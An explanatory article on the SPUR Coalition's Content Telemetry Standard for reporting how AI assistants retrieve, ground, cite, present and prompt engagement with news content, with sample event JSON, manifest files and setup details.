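# The SPUR Coalition's Content Telemetry Standard for AI use of news

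## What the standard is and why publishers asked for it

The Content Telemetry Standard is a voluntary technical specification for reporting how AI systems use published journalism. The SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) Coalition, a non-profit group of news publishers, released version 1.0 on 2 October 2026. Telemetry is data that a system automatically sends out about what it is doing. Here the system is an AI product such as a chatbot or search assistant. SPUR asks the company behind the product to send the publisher a report, called an "event", each time its software retrieves an article, loads it as material for an answer, cites it or presents it to a user, and each time the user acts on it.

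SPUR's announcement, quoted in *Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026), addresses the request to "AI agents and model builders". The standard uses "agent" to mean AI software that fetches content and uses it to answer a question or do a task. The specification is open source and on GitHub, so developers can build it into their products without asking SPUR first. Adoption is voluntary, and no AI company had publicly committed to the standard three days after its release, according to *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

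### How an assistant uses a news article

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a central bank raised interest rates this morning. The language model finished its training weeks or months ago, so it has no information about the decision. The software around the model therefore runs a search, picks some of the results and fetches those pages, either from the publishers' sites or from a cache, a stored copy that the AI company can reuse without visiting the site again. It then loads some or all of the text into the context, which is the text the model receives as input when it writes an answer. The product adds links to some of the pages. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and call the loading step grounding. OpenAttribution, a related project with its own reporting format, describes much the same sequence to developers as a question, a fetch and a response with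 citations.

The software might fetch ten pages, load six and cite three. The three it loaded but didn't cite may have shaped the answer just as much, and a reader can't tell whether they did.

Training uses the same articles differently. A developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it with web crawlers, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts that text well. This happens before anyone asks a question. Afterwards it is usually impossible to tell which article contributed to which answer, because each article's effect is small and spread across billions of numbers. Retrieval is much easier to account for, because a specific article goes into a specific answer at a known time, and the company's own software handles every step. SPUR chose to standardise retrieval first.

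The choice leaves out a good deal of what publishers are angry about. The open letter that launched the coalition, which Tobitt (2026), in *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping*, reported, complained before anything else that the industry's archives had become "foundational training material" for AI systems. Grounding, citation, presentation and engagement are all steps in answering somebody, and a training run answers nobody. Training is also still the larger activity if one goes by raw traffic. The cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security put training crawlers at 67.5% of AI-driven web traffic in its 2026 benchmark report, though Fortune (2026) noted that the share is shrinking. (Traffic is a poor guide to how much each activity matters, though, since one fetched page can feed a great many answers.)

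### What server logs miss

A web server logs the requests it receives. A typical entry records the time, the page, the visitor's network address and the name the visiting software reports, such as ChatGPT-User for OpenAI's live fetcher. A publisher can therefore count the fetches of any bot that reports its real name.

After the fetch, everything happens on the AI company's machines until a reader clicks through to the publisher's site. That click is the only later step the publisher can see. The line in its server log is the same whether the software loaded the article into the context or discarded it, and whether or not the answer named the newspaper.

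Caching makes a publisher's log misleading as well as incomplete. The media journalist Ulrike Langer, writing in July, described a model that serves an article a thousand times from a copy it fetched once, leaving a single, months-old hit in the log. The log can also overstate use. Suppose AI bots fetch a live blog 500 times in a day and mostly discard it, while an investigation that one bot fetched once in March has since gone into 1,000 answers. An editor or sales director who relied on the log would conclude that the live blog is worth 500 times as much to AI companies as the investigation. They would be badly wrong, and they could not detect the mistake from the log.

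The visitor may also not be the AI company. According to Abu-Fadel, SPUR's technical lead, Alex Springer, told the trade publication Digiday that companies can get publishers' material through free credits from scraping and grounding services such as Exa or Parallel far faster than they can negotiate permission. When such a service fetches the text, the log identifies the service at best, and the publisher cannot see whose product received it. The use of bots that identify themselves may also be temporary. A chapter on agents and headless browsers in TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* for the second quarter of 2025 placed purpose-built crawlers such as ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot in a "first wave" of AI applications. A headless browser is ordinary browser software running without a screen, and its visits can look much like a person's in a log.

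### How much AI systems fetch, and what comes back

Most figures on this traffic come from companies that sell bot protection or charge for bot access, which is a reason to treat the more alarming figures with some care.

Akamai's *Publishing Industry Under Attack* (2026) reports that AI bot activity quadrupled during 2025, a 300% increase. Akamai, which sells bot protection, found that 13% of AI bot traffic went to the media industry and that 40% of that portion went to publishing organisations. Publishers therefore received about 5% of all the AI bot traffic Akamai saw.

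TollBit runs a marketplace where AI companies pay for access to publishers' pages, so it gains when publishers conclude that they are losing out. It found that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 violated the site's robots.txt, the file that lists what bots may fetch. Digiday reported from the same data that human visits to sites fell by 5% from the third quarter to the fourth, after rising by 1% the quarter before. The drop is weak evidence of harm by itself, because news traffic varies with the season and with events, and the figure doesn't distinguish readers who got their answer from a chatbot from readers who were tired of the news.

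DataDome, another seller of bot management, counted 9 billion requests from Meta's AI bots in the second quarter of 2026 and no visits in return, according to TechRadar's *Meta’s AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests*. The count covers websites of every kind, not only news sites. Digiday reported DataDome figures showing that ChatGPT-User fetched 6% fewer pages in that quarter than in the one before, while people using ChatGPT clicked through to websites 17% more often. So the pattern of more scraping and fewer readers holds for some AI products, but in that quarter it did not hold for ChatGPT, the most important one for referrals.

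None of these firms can say how many answers an article was used in. They count requests and visits, so, like the publisher, they can't track an article after it leaves the publisher's site.

### Selling without a meter

The missing count matters most when a publisher sits down to negotiate a licence. The AI company can work out which articles its systems fetched, how often and for what. The publisher has to name a price without any of that. David Buttle, founder of the consultancy DJB Strategies and a main architect of the standard, knows the position from experience: he was heavily involved in the Financial Times' deal with OpenAI, and he told Langer that the early agreements were not built around usage data. (Sweeting calls him a co-founder of SPUR.)

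Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times, offers a gentler reason for wanting the data. He says that publishers who can see where their work is useful to people asking AI systems questions will know where to spend effort, and that the AI products will then improve too. Tobitt (2026), in *SPUR publishes ‘common language’ for tracking AI use of publisher content*, quotes him calling this a "virtuous circle". He may well be right, but an AI company could benefit from better journalism without sending publishers any reports, so the argument is a better reason for publishers to want telemetry than for AI companies to supply it.

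Not every publisher agrees that the problem needs a coalition. Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of Le Monde, has signed deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta that guarantee a minimum payment. At the World News Media Congress in Marseille in June, he asked why his company should join a group only to "be on the passenger seat and pay fees". A guaranteed minimum does make counting much less urgent, since the publisher gets that money whatever the count is. Buttle, who has debated this with Dreyfus on stage, told Langer he thinks OpenAI was paying to remove a legal threat and would use Le Monde's journalism with or without a deal. He also said that a publisher can take the money and still join the coalition, as the Guardian and the Financial Times have done with their own OpenAI deals.

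That last observation is hard to dispute. The claim that AI companies will use the content regardless is a weaker argument for SPUR, because a company willing to use content without a licence is unlikely to volunteer a record of what it took. Dreyfus's position seems weakest at renewal. When a fixed-payment deal expires, Le Monde will have to argue for the next payment, quite possibly with a company that has usage figures Le Monde lacks.

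### The coalition

In June 2025, about a year before the standard, Slade told a London media conference that publishers were each spending more every year "just trying to hold stuff back", and suggested a "kind of NATO for news". The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph then founded SPUR, and their chief executives signed the open letter inviting others to join.

Sources disagree about when that was. Even SPUR's own pages conflict: a release on the arrival of the Belgian group Mediahuis gives March 2026 for the launch, while SPUR Coalition's June release on its expansion has "the end of February". Tobitt's report of the launch carries the date 26 February, which settles it. (A second slip to watch for is the founder list. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* has The Times of London among the founders. SPUR lists the Telegraph,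 and not The Times.)

SPUR's stated aim is to shape the technical and commercial conditions under which publishers can control and monitor how generative AI uses their work. According to SPUR Coalition's *Frequently asked questions*, it is "not a collective licensing organisation", and members keep full control of their own deals. SPUR does not set prices, but at its launch the founders planned to form a view on which pricing structure works best, such as a charge per crawl or per answer. Members fund all of SPUR's work. Telemetry is the most developed part so far, but SPUR also tests how well publishers' defences hold up against scrapers. The Independent Media Association, a member, reported in August that the first round of tests was complete.

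Publishers have a poor record with alliances. Alessandro De Zanche, a consultant who used to work at News UK, told Digiday that they failed to stop automated trading from turning their advertising space into a commodity, and that their joint sales ventures ended up as one channel among dozens. De Zanche thinks SPUR has a better chance because its members are cooperating on who may use their work and on what terms, and because lawyers, editors and chief executives are running it instead of advertising technology staff. This difference from earlier alliances is real, but it may get harder to maintain once members have usage data, because they will want to make money from it and each will then be negotiating alone again.

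### From draft to version 1.0

SPUR published the draft standard on 12 June 2026 and asked for comments by 10 July. "We want the draft pulled apart before anything hardens," Springer said at the time, in a statement that Tobitt quotes. SPUR later moved the deadline to 24 July. During the consultation, it held a workshop in London, where Microsoft and the content delivery company Fastly gave feedback.

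SPUR revised the draft in response to the comments, and by August it was telling members that it had strengthened the privacy protections and made the reporting less dependent on any one vendor. Version 1.0 covers images, video and audio as well as text, and Springer said the revisions make it easier to combine with C2PA, a standard for recording where a media file came from. The event called "displayed" in the June draft is now called "presented". Articles and code samples written over the summer need checking against the October text.

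SPUR's membership grew while the standard was being drafted. Mediahuis joined in the spring and the French group CMA Media in June, both as founding members, a title SPUR still gives to organisations that joined after the launch. The Associated Press became the first American founding member on 9 July. As a news agency, it earns most of its income from licensing, so its decision to join was a more telling endorsement than most. On 12 October SPUR announced more than 40 new members at once, including the New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist. The New York Times has been suing OpenAI since December 2023 and has one AI licensing agreement, with Amazon (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). It evidently sees lawsuits, licences and common standards as worth pursuing together.

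SPUR's membership has grown, but published totals for October differ. SPUR counted 36 publishers and affiliated organisations in early June and almost 60 members in August. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *NYT, AFP and The Economist join SPUR coalition on AI content use*, cites Reuters for a mid-October total of more than 80 members in over 20 countries. Sweeting, writing on 19 October, gives a total of 76, including 43 newcomers. That would leave 33 earlier members, fewer than SPUR already had in June. The October announcement may have included organisations that had joined over the summer (Sweeting lists the Associated Press among the newcomers), or the counts may differ in how they include trade bodies. The total has changed again since then, as Owen (2026), in *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*, reports that DMGT, the owner of the Daily Mail, joined SPUR's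 board in November.

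## The five events an AI company is asked to record

The five events are retrieved, grounded, cited, presented and engaged. It can be hard to decide whether a particular use of an article counts as one of them, and publishers may one day charge by the number of events.

In an invented example, someone asks an assistant why the central bank raised interest rates this morning and what that will do to their mortgage. The assistant retrieves ten articles, three of them from one newspaper, the Courier: a news report from this morning, a live blog, and last month's explainer on fixed-rate mortgages. It fetches the news report and the live blog from the Courier's website, but it already has the explainer in its cache. It loads four of the ten articles into the context, including the Courier's news report and explainer. The answer cites two articles, including the Courier's news report, which is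 linked under the answer. The user reads the answer and closes the app without clicking.

| Courier article | In the Courier's log | Retrieved | Grounded | Cited | Presented | Engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mortgage explainer (from cache) | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Live blog | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **2** | **1** | **1** | **0** |

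The Courier's log has no record of the explainer, which may well have supplied everything the answer said about mortgages. If the AI company followed the standard, the Courier would receive seven events, two of them about the explainer. It still wouldn't learn that the assistant had loaded four articles in total, because under the SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile*, the service that receives the events shows each publisher only its own.

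### What an event looks like

The field names below come from OpenAttribution, whose API reference describes a v0.1 preview from before the October release. SPUR and OpenAttribution have each published a profile (a set of extra requirements) on top of the same v0.1 event format, so the preview is a good guide to how the events work. It is less reliable for exact names, since OpenAttribution's *Changelog* warns developers to expect breaking changes (ones that stop older software from working) between previews. Anyone writing code should take the names from version 1.0 on GitHub.

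In the v0.1 format, the report that the assistant loaded the Courier's explainer would look roughly like this, with a shortened address and made-up identifiers:

```json
{
  "id": "evt-0417",
  "type": "content_grounded",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-20T09:14:03Z",
  "source_role": "agent",
  "session_id": "ses-88",
  "content_url": "courier.example/fixed-rate-mortgages",
  "data": {
    "scope": "session",
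    "cached": true,
    "tokens_ingested": 2100
  }
}
```

The fields above "data" can appear on any type of event. "source_role" identifies who is reporting, in this case the assistant. "session_id" is the same for every event in one conversation, so the Courier can tell that the same conversation used its explainer and cited its news report. "content_url" is the article's address. An event can also include a "content_id", a permanent identifier that doesn't depend on the address, like a book's ISBN or an academic paper's DOI. Most news articles don't have one.

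The "data" block varies with the type of event. Here it shows that the assistant loaded 2,100 tokens of text from a cache. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 1,600 words, probably the whole explainer.

A separate setting, the privacy level, controls how much an event reveals about the user's question. The Courier doesn't need the question to count its articles.

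### Retrieved

A retrieved event means the assistant fetched a piece of content. It needs little more than the content's address, the time and the identity of whoever reports the event, though a publisher's server can add the name the bot gave.

Parties other than the AI company can also report a fetch. The v0.1 format allows four kinds of reporter: the assistant ("agent"), the publisher's web server ("origin"), a delivery network such as Cloudflare or Fastly that passes the publisher's pages to visitors ("edge"), and a content marketplace or licensed repository ("index"). A publisher can therefore start sending retrieved events about its own site without anyone else's cooperation, at least for bots that identify themselves accurately.

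Several of these reporters may report the same fetch. If the Courier's server reports its two fetches and the assistant reports its three retrievals, the receiving service gets five reports about three retrievals. To prevent double counting, the assistant can attach an identifier to its request for the page, and the Courier's server copies that identifier into its own report. The receiving service then merges reports with the same identifier. Without an identifier, somebody has to match the reports by address and time, which is error-prone on a busy news site where many bots request the same story within seconds.

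It is unclear whether using a cached copy should produce a retrieved event. OpenAttribution's API reference defines a retrieval as content "fetched from source". OpenAttribution's *Know when AI uses your content* says cached material still produces a grounded event in every session it influences, but doesn't mention a retrieved event. If cached copies don't count as retrievals, the Courier would get two retrieved events, and the first report about the explainer would be the grounded one. Langer, describing the June draft, wrote that retrieved fires whether the copy comes from the publisher's site or from a cache, so the table above counts three. Her version is the better rule, because otherwise an AI company could cut its retrieved count to almost nothing by keeping its copies for longer, while using the same articles.

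Only the AI company can see the cached retrieval, so the Courier couldn't compare it against its own log as it could the other two.

### Grounded

SPUR's announcement and press coverage of it define "grounded" slightly differently. The announcement, which Sweeting quotes, describes grounded content as "used as the underlying evidence or reference for an AI answer". Abu-Fadel describes grounding in version 1.0 as content entering the context used to generate a response.

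Ordinary software loads text into a model's context, so a program can log that step exactly. AI companies have no routine way to tell, for each article in each answer, whether the model then used the text as evidence, because that depends on what happened inside the model. Suppose the assistant loads the Courier's explainer, but the model writes the part of the answer about mortgages entirely from another newspaper's article, which covers them more clearly. The explainer counts as grounded under Abu-Fadel's definition, but arguably not under SPUR's.

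Companies will presumably log the loading, because they can. Publishers should then read a grounded event as a record that the model had their article in front of it. OpenAttribution goes further and describes grounding as capturing "what actually influenced the response", which is more than the event can establish. (How far an article has to influence an answer before it earns anything is a question about price.)

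Only the AI company, or whoever runs the assistant's software, can observe grounding, because it involves neither the publisher's server nor the user. In v0.1, the grounded event has three fields of its own. The "cached" field records whether the text came from a stored copy. The "tokens_ingested" field records how much of the text the assistant loaded. Many systems cut long articles into passages and load only the ones that seem relevant. Loading one paragraph of the Courier's live blog or the whole of its explainer would produce one grounded event in each case, and only the token counts would show the difference in how much was loaded. The "scope" field gives the part of the conversation the event applies to.

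Search snippets are hard to classify. Before an assistant opens any pages, its software often gives the model a list of search results to choose from, each with a headline and a sentence or two of text. Suppose the model sees the Courier's headline and snippet and decides not to open the article. Some of the Courier's text, perhaps 40 tokens, is now in the context. That looks like grounding under the loading definition, but under the evidence definition it counts only if the answer drew on the snippet. It may have, since a snippet is often enough for a simple fact such as the new interest rate. In that case the Courier would have supplied the answer even though the assistant never fetched its article. Neither definition settles the matter, so a publisher that cares about snippets should address them explicitly in its licence.

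The gap between retrieved and grounded events also depends on how a company builds its product. OpenAttribution gives the example of an agent that fetches 30 articles and loads only 3 into its context. Other agents load the text of every page they fetch. An assistant that does this would report three grounded events to the Courier instead of two, including one for the live blog, even if it wrote the same answer. The higher count would not mean that it relied more on the Courier's journalism.

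### Cited

An assistant records a cited event when its answer explicitly refers to the content. Digiday's explanation of the June draft was that the AI "explicitly credits or links back" to it, so an answer that names the Courier without linking to it would count. The report about the Courier's news story might look like this in v0.1:

```json
{
  "id": "evt-0421",
  "type": "content_cited",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-20T09:14:07Z",
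  "source_role": "agent",
  "session_id": "ses-88",
  "content_url": "courier.example/rates-rise",
  "data": {
    "citation_type": "paraphrase",
    "excerpt_tokens": 60,
    "position": "primary"
  }
}
```

"citation_type" distinguishes, for example, a paraphrase from a direct quotation. "excerpt_tokens" is a length, presumably of the passage in the answer that draws on the article, and "position" indicates how prominent the citation is. A publisher might value a quotation at the top of an answer very differently from the fourth of five links, and a count of citations alone would not show the difference.

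The assistant's software reports the event because only it has access to every answer. A user also sees the citation but has no reason to tell the publisher.

The citation type "paraphrase" could mislead. If the answer's mortgage paragraph closely follows the Courier's explainer but never mentions it, the explainer counts as grounded, not cited. OpenAttribution treats uncredited influence as grounding without citation, and notes that an article can shape every answer in a session and never receive credit. A publisher will want to compare its grounded and cited counts, because an assistant that grounds its answers in hundreds of the publisher's articles and cites a handful is giving very little credit for what it uses.

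A citation can also be wrong. If the assistant attributed to the Courier a forecast that the Courier never printed, the AI company would record a normal cited event, and no v0.1 field would mark the error. Newspapers that worry about chatbots attributing false claims to them will need another way to find those claims.

### Presented

The "presented" event covers showing the user the content or a reference to it. Both v0.1 and the June draft called it "displayed", and OpenAttribution's *Glossary* describes it as the user seeing content in a card, a sidebar or something similar.

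Presentation and citation can occur separately, though in the Courier's case they occur together. An assistant might show a row of related stories beside an answer that refers to none of them, in which case the stories are presented but not cited. If an answer's references are hidden behind a "Sources" button that the user never presses, those articles are cited, but it would be hard to call them presented.

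Accounts of the draft disagree about how much the user has to see. Digiday wrote that parts of the publisher's content must appear in the response, and Langer asked whether the user saw an excerpt. A plain link would not count under either description. The Courier's single presented event counts only under a broader meaning, in which a reference to the article is enough, and its total would be zero under the narrower one. Figures from the summer may therefore not be comparable with figures from an assistant that follows version 1.0 unless both use the same meaning.

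The app on the user's screen observes this event, and that app may not belong to the company that made the model. Many businesses build assistants on a model rented from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model company may know which articles its search tool fetched and which ones the answer cites, but the business that built the app decides whether to show the links. The v0.1 role "agent" covers both companies. They would have to agree on who sends which events, or the Courier could receive some events twice and others not at all.

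An agent can ground a summary in the Courier's work and cite that work without presenting it to anyone. This could happen when a piece of software asks the agent to summarize overnight news and then passes the summary to another program. The v0.1 format has a field that records whether a user or another agent started the session, which would help a publisher separate this use from ordinary questions.

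### Engaged

The user triggers this event by acting on what the assistant has shown, most obviously by clicking a link. OpenAttribution gives "link_click" as its example for the "engagement_type" field.

The assistant's own app can usually detect the click. The destination website detects the visit, and v0.1 includes a way to connect that visit to the conversation it came from. The agent adds a short code, called a click token, to the outgoing link. The destination site, or an advertising network working for it, reports the click with the code, and the telemetry service looks up the session. OpenAttribution designed this mainly for shopping, where a retailer wants to know which review a customer came from. The codes expire after 90 days.

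Definitions of engagement vary more than those of the other four events. OpenAttribution's glossary requires the user to interact with the cited content, for example by clicking through or expanding it. Tobitt's report on the June draft adds copying, sharing and directing an agent to act. Digiday's description includes time spent reading the response.

On Digiday's version, the user in the example has engaged, because they read the answer before closing the app. The Courier's engaged total is zero under OpenAttribution's stricter rule, which is more useful. Nearly everyone who asks a question reads at least some of the answer, so if reading counted, the engaged total would be close to the presented total and add little information. Under either rule, publishers should ask for the figures by type of engagement, because a click, unlike a copied sentence, brings a reader who might subscribe.

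Directing an agent to act deserves more attention than it has had. Suppose the answer cites the Courier's comparison of mortgage lenders, and the user tells the assistant to apply to the top-ranked lender. The Courier's work has led directly to a transaction worth a lot of money to the lender, without the user visiting the Courier's site. If version 1.0 treats that instruction as engagement, as Tobitt says the draft did, the Courier would at least find out about it.

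### Articles that arrive by another route

Assistants get articles from search and scraping services such as Exa and Parallel, as well as from publishers and their own caches. The standard can cover articles from these services if the AI company cooperates. When the assistant receives the text of the Courier's live blog from such a service, it can still report a retrieved event with the Courier's address, followed by a grounded event if it loads the text.

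This works only if the service passes on each article's original address with the text. If it returns a digest of several articles without sources, the assistant cannot tell which articles to report.

The service's own duties are less clear. In v0.1 the "index" role belongs to content marketplaces and licensed repositories, and OpenAttribution asks them to report a retrieval each time an agent fetches content through them. They don't need to know about the conversation, because the agent reports that. A scraping service that copied the Courier's site without permission is not a licensed repository, and it has a reason not to tell the Courier what it passed on. There is also no event for the service's original crawl if it copied the site weeks before anybody asked a question.

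Syndication is a bigger problem for some of SPUR's own members. Many newspapers publish the same Associated Press story on their websites, and an assistant might load any of those copies. In v0.1, the address in the event is normally the canonical one, which is the address a page declares as its main version. If the Courier's copy of an AP story lists AP's page as canonical, the event can go to AP, but if it lists its own address, the event goes to the Courier. AP would not see it in that case, because OpenAttribution limits each publisher to data about domains it has proved it owns.

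OpenAttribution's rule for marketplaces and similar services is to report against the original content_id, so that uses of every copy are counted together. This is sensible, but it assumes that the identifier exists and that each newspaper keeps it when republishing the story. Text agencies and their customers would first have to agree on an identifier. For now, the standard only partly covers syndicated copies, and an agency that wants a full count should probably write the identifier into its contracts with newspapers as well as its licences with AI companies.

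### Summaries and follow-up questions

In many assistants, a smaller and cheaper model first reads the article and summarizes it in a few sentences, and the main model receives only that summary.

Under SPUR's wording, the Courier's explainer should still count as grounded, because it is still the underlying evidence for whatever the answer says about mortgages. Under the loading definition, a company could argue that its own summary, rather than the article, entered the context in which the model wrote the answer. That argument would let almost any company avoid recording almost any grounded event by adding one simple step to its software, so it can't be what SPUR intends. But the v0.1 sample has no field to show that a summary stood in for the article, and it is unclear whether "tokens_ingested" should then be the 2,100 tokens that the small model read or the 150 that it passed on. A licence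 that pays by the token needs to specify which number to use.

Follow-up questions complicate the count. Suppose the user keeps the app open and asks two more questions about fixed-rate deals. The explainer is still in the context, so the model can use it for each answer. The v0.1 sample event has the scope "session", and OpenAttribution describes a grounding event in every session that an article influences, so one grounded event would cover all three answers. If the third answer credits the explainer, the Courier's cited total rises from one to two, while its grounded total stays at two.

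So a single quick answer and an hour of questions about the same article can look identical in the grounded column. The format does allow more detailed records. It has separate events for the start and end of each turn (one question and its answer), and the "scope" field would be pointless if "session" were its only possible value. If the user starts a new conversation the next day, a new session begins, and loading the explainer again produces a new grounded event. The agent can also list earlier sessions when it opens a new one, so that a later purchase or click can be connected with what the user read the day before.

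### What a model learned in training

If a model explains fixed-rate deals from what it learned in training, the assistant doesn't retrieve or load anything, so the Courier receives no events. Even if the answer names the Courier, the assistant has no article address to put in a report.

OpenAttribution has an optional field for information about training data, from which a publisher might learn where a model's training data came from. But the field is in an identity document, where an AI company describes its agent, and OpenAttribution's *Specifications* keeps that document separate from the telemetry events.

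Training crawls can still be counted as retrieved events by accident. A publisher's server reports a visit when it recognises the name of an AI bot, and one of the sample retrieved events in OpenAttribution's API reference names ClaudeBot, the crawler Anthropic uses to collect training data. A server set up this way would report a training crawl and a live fetch for a user's question as the same kind of event. A crawler that copies the Courier's whole archive overnight would then add hundreds of thousands of retrieved events with no grounded events to follow. Someone comparing the two totals might wrongly conclude that AI assistants fetch the Courier's work constantly but hardly ever use it. Publishers that report from their own servers should sort the bots by purpose before counting events.

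### What changed between the drafts and version 1.0

OpenAttribution made grounding, the most important of the five events, a separate stage only in May 2026, a month before SPUR published its draft. Some of OpenAttribution's developer pages still go straight from fetching content to citing it. A developer who followed that sequence would build an assistant that reports nothing about the Courier's explainer, because the answer never cited it.

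Between June and October, SPUR kept the five stages and extended them to images, video and audio. This matters a good deal to the BBC and Sky News, which publish much of their journalism as broadcasts and clips.

Some of the stages are harder to apply to other media. Retrieving a video is much like retrieving an article, but grounding is harder to define, since an assistant might give the model the video itself, a selection of still frames, or only a transcript. Because a transcript is made from the video, it raises the same question as a summary. Token counts also stop being comparable, because a short clip can take up many thousands of tokens when a model processes the pictures and a few hundred when it reads the transcript. A broadcaster and a newspaper with the same number of tokens loaded may have contributed very different amounts of journalism.

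The new name "presented" fits the wider range of media better than "displayed" did, because a voice assistant can play ten seconds of a radio report, or read out the name of the newspaper it is relying on, without displaying anything. Software written for the June draft will still send the old name, so a service that receives events from both versions has to treat the two names as one event or it will undercount.

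The standard fits more closely with C2PA on how to identify a file after it leaves its owner's website. A camera or editing program that supports C2PA attaches a signed record to a photo or video, stating who made the file and how it has changed since. Software can use the signature to detect tampering with the record.

C2PA's signed records could help with the weakest part of the event format, its reliance on web addresses. If somebody posts a Courier photograph on a forum and an assistant finds it there, the retrieved event will contain the forum's address. If the signed record is still attached to the photo, the assistant can use it to identify the Courier as the owner and include that in the report, so the event can reach the right owner. C2PA covers the file's history until the assistant finds it, and telemetry covers what the assistant does next.

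This may not work reliably, because many websites strip such records from pictures when people upload them, and screenshots don't contain them. A signed record in a media file also doesn't help with ordinary articles, which people copy as plain text, so for those the publisher still has to rely on the address.

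## How the reports are sent and how much they reveal

After recording an event, an AI company looks up where to send it in the publisher's manifest, a small file at a fixed address on the publisher's website that identifies the owner and gives a destination for events. The destination is normally a telemetry consumer, a service that receives events from many AI companies and shows each publisher only its own. A publisher that reports fetches of its own pages can send those events to the same service.

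### OpenAttribution's part in the standard

OpenAttribution, a not-for-profit company registered in England, published working instructions for most of this in the spring of 2026, before SPUR's first draft. Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, wrote its launch post, *An open standard for AI content attribution*. The post lists nine founding supporters, most of them from affiliate marketing, in which retailers pay websites a commission for sending them shoppers. This explains some features that most newspapers don't need, such as a field for how much the customer spent.

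Both organisations' profiles build on the same v0.1 event format, which is good evidence of a shared origin, but their documents are not interchangeable. For example, they use different file names for the manifest.

### The manifest

In the format that OpenAttribution's *The .well-known file* sets out, the manifest of the Courier, the invented newspaper from the previous section, would look roughly like this:

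```json
{
  "openattribution": {
    "version": "0.1",
    "telemetry_endpoint": "telemetry.example/events",
    "verification": "oa-verify=3b9e-courier"
  }
}
```

"telemetry_endpoint" is where events are sent. "verification" holds a code that the telemetry service issued to the Courier. The service looks for this code on the Courier's website to confirm that whoever registered the domain with it controls the domain. Without such a check, anyone could register a newspaper's domain and read its figures.

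This is an early version of the file. OpenAttribution's May glossary adds the owner's role, contact and policy links, and optional signing keys, and it adds ".json" to the file name. In the SPUR Coalition's draft profile, the file is /.well-known/content-telemetry.json and contains the signing keys, the domains the owner claims and the endpoint. A publisher that set up with OpenAttribution in the spring will probably need a second file.

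The "/.well-known/" folder is a place on a website where software can look for standard files without searching. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the official register of names in that folder, *Well-Known URIs* (2010), which had no entry for either organisation's file on 26 October 2026. Either file works without an entry, but an entry would stop another project from claiming the same name and give developers an official pointer to the specification. The register has provisional entries for trust.txt, from JournalList.net, and for tdmrep.json.

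OpenAttribution allows one destination per domain. If the Courier wants its figures in two analytics tools, it gives each tool permission to read them from the telemetry service, and it can withdraw that permission at any time.

### What the publisher sets up

According to OpenAttribution's *Quickstart*, a site that uses Cloudflare, even on the free plan, can be set up in about five minutes. The publisher registers its domain, proves that it controls the domain, and receives a key that lets its software send events. It then installs a small open-source program on Cloudflare's network. The program checks whether each visitor looks like an AI bot and, if so, sends a retrieved event after delivering the page, so the visitor doesn't wait. Other networks may be slower. OpenAttribution's sample code for Amazon's network holds each bot request until the report has been sent, which adds about 50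 to 200 milliseconds.

To test the program, the publisher requests one of its own pages under the name GPTBot and waits a few seconds for the event to appear. (The test also shows how little the name proves, since anyone else can do the same.)

On Cloudflare's cheaper plans, the program recognises about 40 bots by name. It misses OpenAI's Operator, which looks like the Chrome browser, and Grok, which looks like Safari. It also can't separate Google's AI training from ordinary search, because both use the name Googlebot. The enterprise plan can catch these through Cloudflare's own bot classification.

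The enterprise code in OpenAttribution's *Cloudflare* guide has the opposite fault. It reports every visitor that Cloudflare has verified as a bot or scored as probably automated, and it labels any that fall outside Cloudflare's AI categories "training". Cloudflare's verified bots include ordinary search crawlers and services that check whether a site is up, so a publisher that installed the code unchanged would count many of those visits as AI training crawls. The publisher should limit the code to Cloudflare's three AI categories, though it will then miss some disguised bots.

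### What the AI company sets up

An AI company has more to do. It must first apply to OpenAttribution, which lets publishers register themselves but approves AI companies one at a time and then issues each a key. SPUR is developing tools to make the work easier, according to the October announcement that Sweeting quotes.

OpenAttribution's *Agent integration* and the later API reference together give this sequence:

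1. Before fetching a page, the agent looks for the site's manifest. It can keep the result for an hour or more, because the file rarely changes.
2. It creates a random identifier for the fetch and sends it along with the request for the page.
3. It opens a session with the telemetry service, which returns a session number.
4. It sends an event for each step, with the session number attached.
5. It closes the session and can add an outcome, such as a purchase.

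The agent would send about 18 events for the question about interest rates: ten for retrieving articles, four for loading them, two for citing them and two for showing the links. A company that answered 100 million such questions a day would send 1.8 billion events. Each event is tiny, but receiving and storing them all costs money.

It isn't entirely clear when a session should begin. OpenAttribution's *API reference* tells developers to open one at the start of a user's turn and to close it when the conversation ends. A developer who opened a new session for every turn would split a three-question conversation into three sessions. If the Courier's explainer stayed in the context throughout, it could produce three grounded events instead of one.

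### Joining two reports of the same fetch

The four kinds of reporter in the v0.1 format each observe a different part of what happens.

| Observer | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's server ("origin") | Requests that reach the server | Pages that the delivery network serves from its own copy |
| Delivery network ("edge") | Every request that passes through the network | Anything after the fetch |
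| Marketplace ("index") | Fetches through the marketplace | Direct fetches, and anything after the fetch |
| AI software ("agent") | All five stages, including use of cached copies | Sometimes what happens in another company's app |

A publisher that reports from both its server and its delivery network can count the same activity twice, even before any AI company sends a report. Unless both reports carry the same identifier, the publisher should report from only one, usually the delivery network, which records more.

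The identifier belongs to one fetch and is unrelated to the user's identity. OpenAttribution's *Reporting paths* treats two reports with the same identifier and the same address as one retrieval reported by two parties, but the addresses often differ. Suppose the agent requests the Courier's news report through a link ending in "?source=newsletter". OpenAttribution's Cloudflare code reports the full address, while the agent should report the canonical address, which doesn't have that ending. A service that followed the rule strictly would count two retrievals. The sample code for Amazon's network drops the ending, so the address reported for the same fetch can depend on which delivery network the publisher uses.

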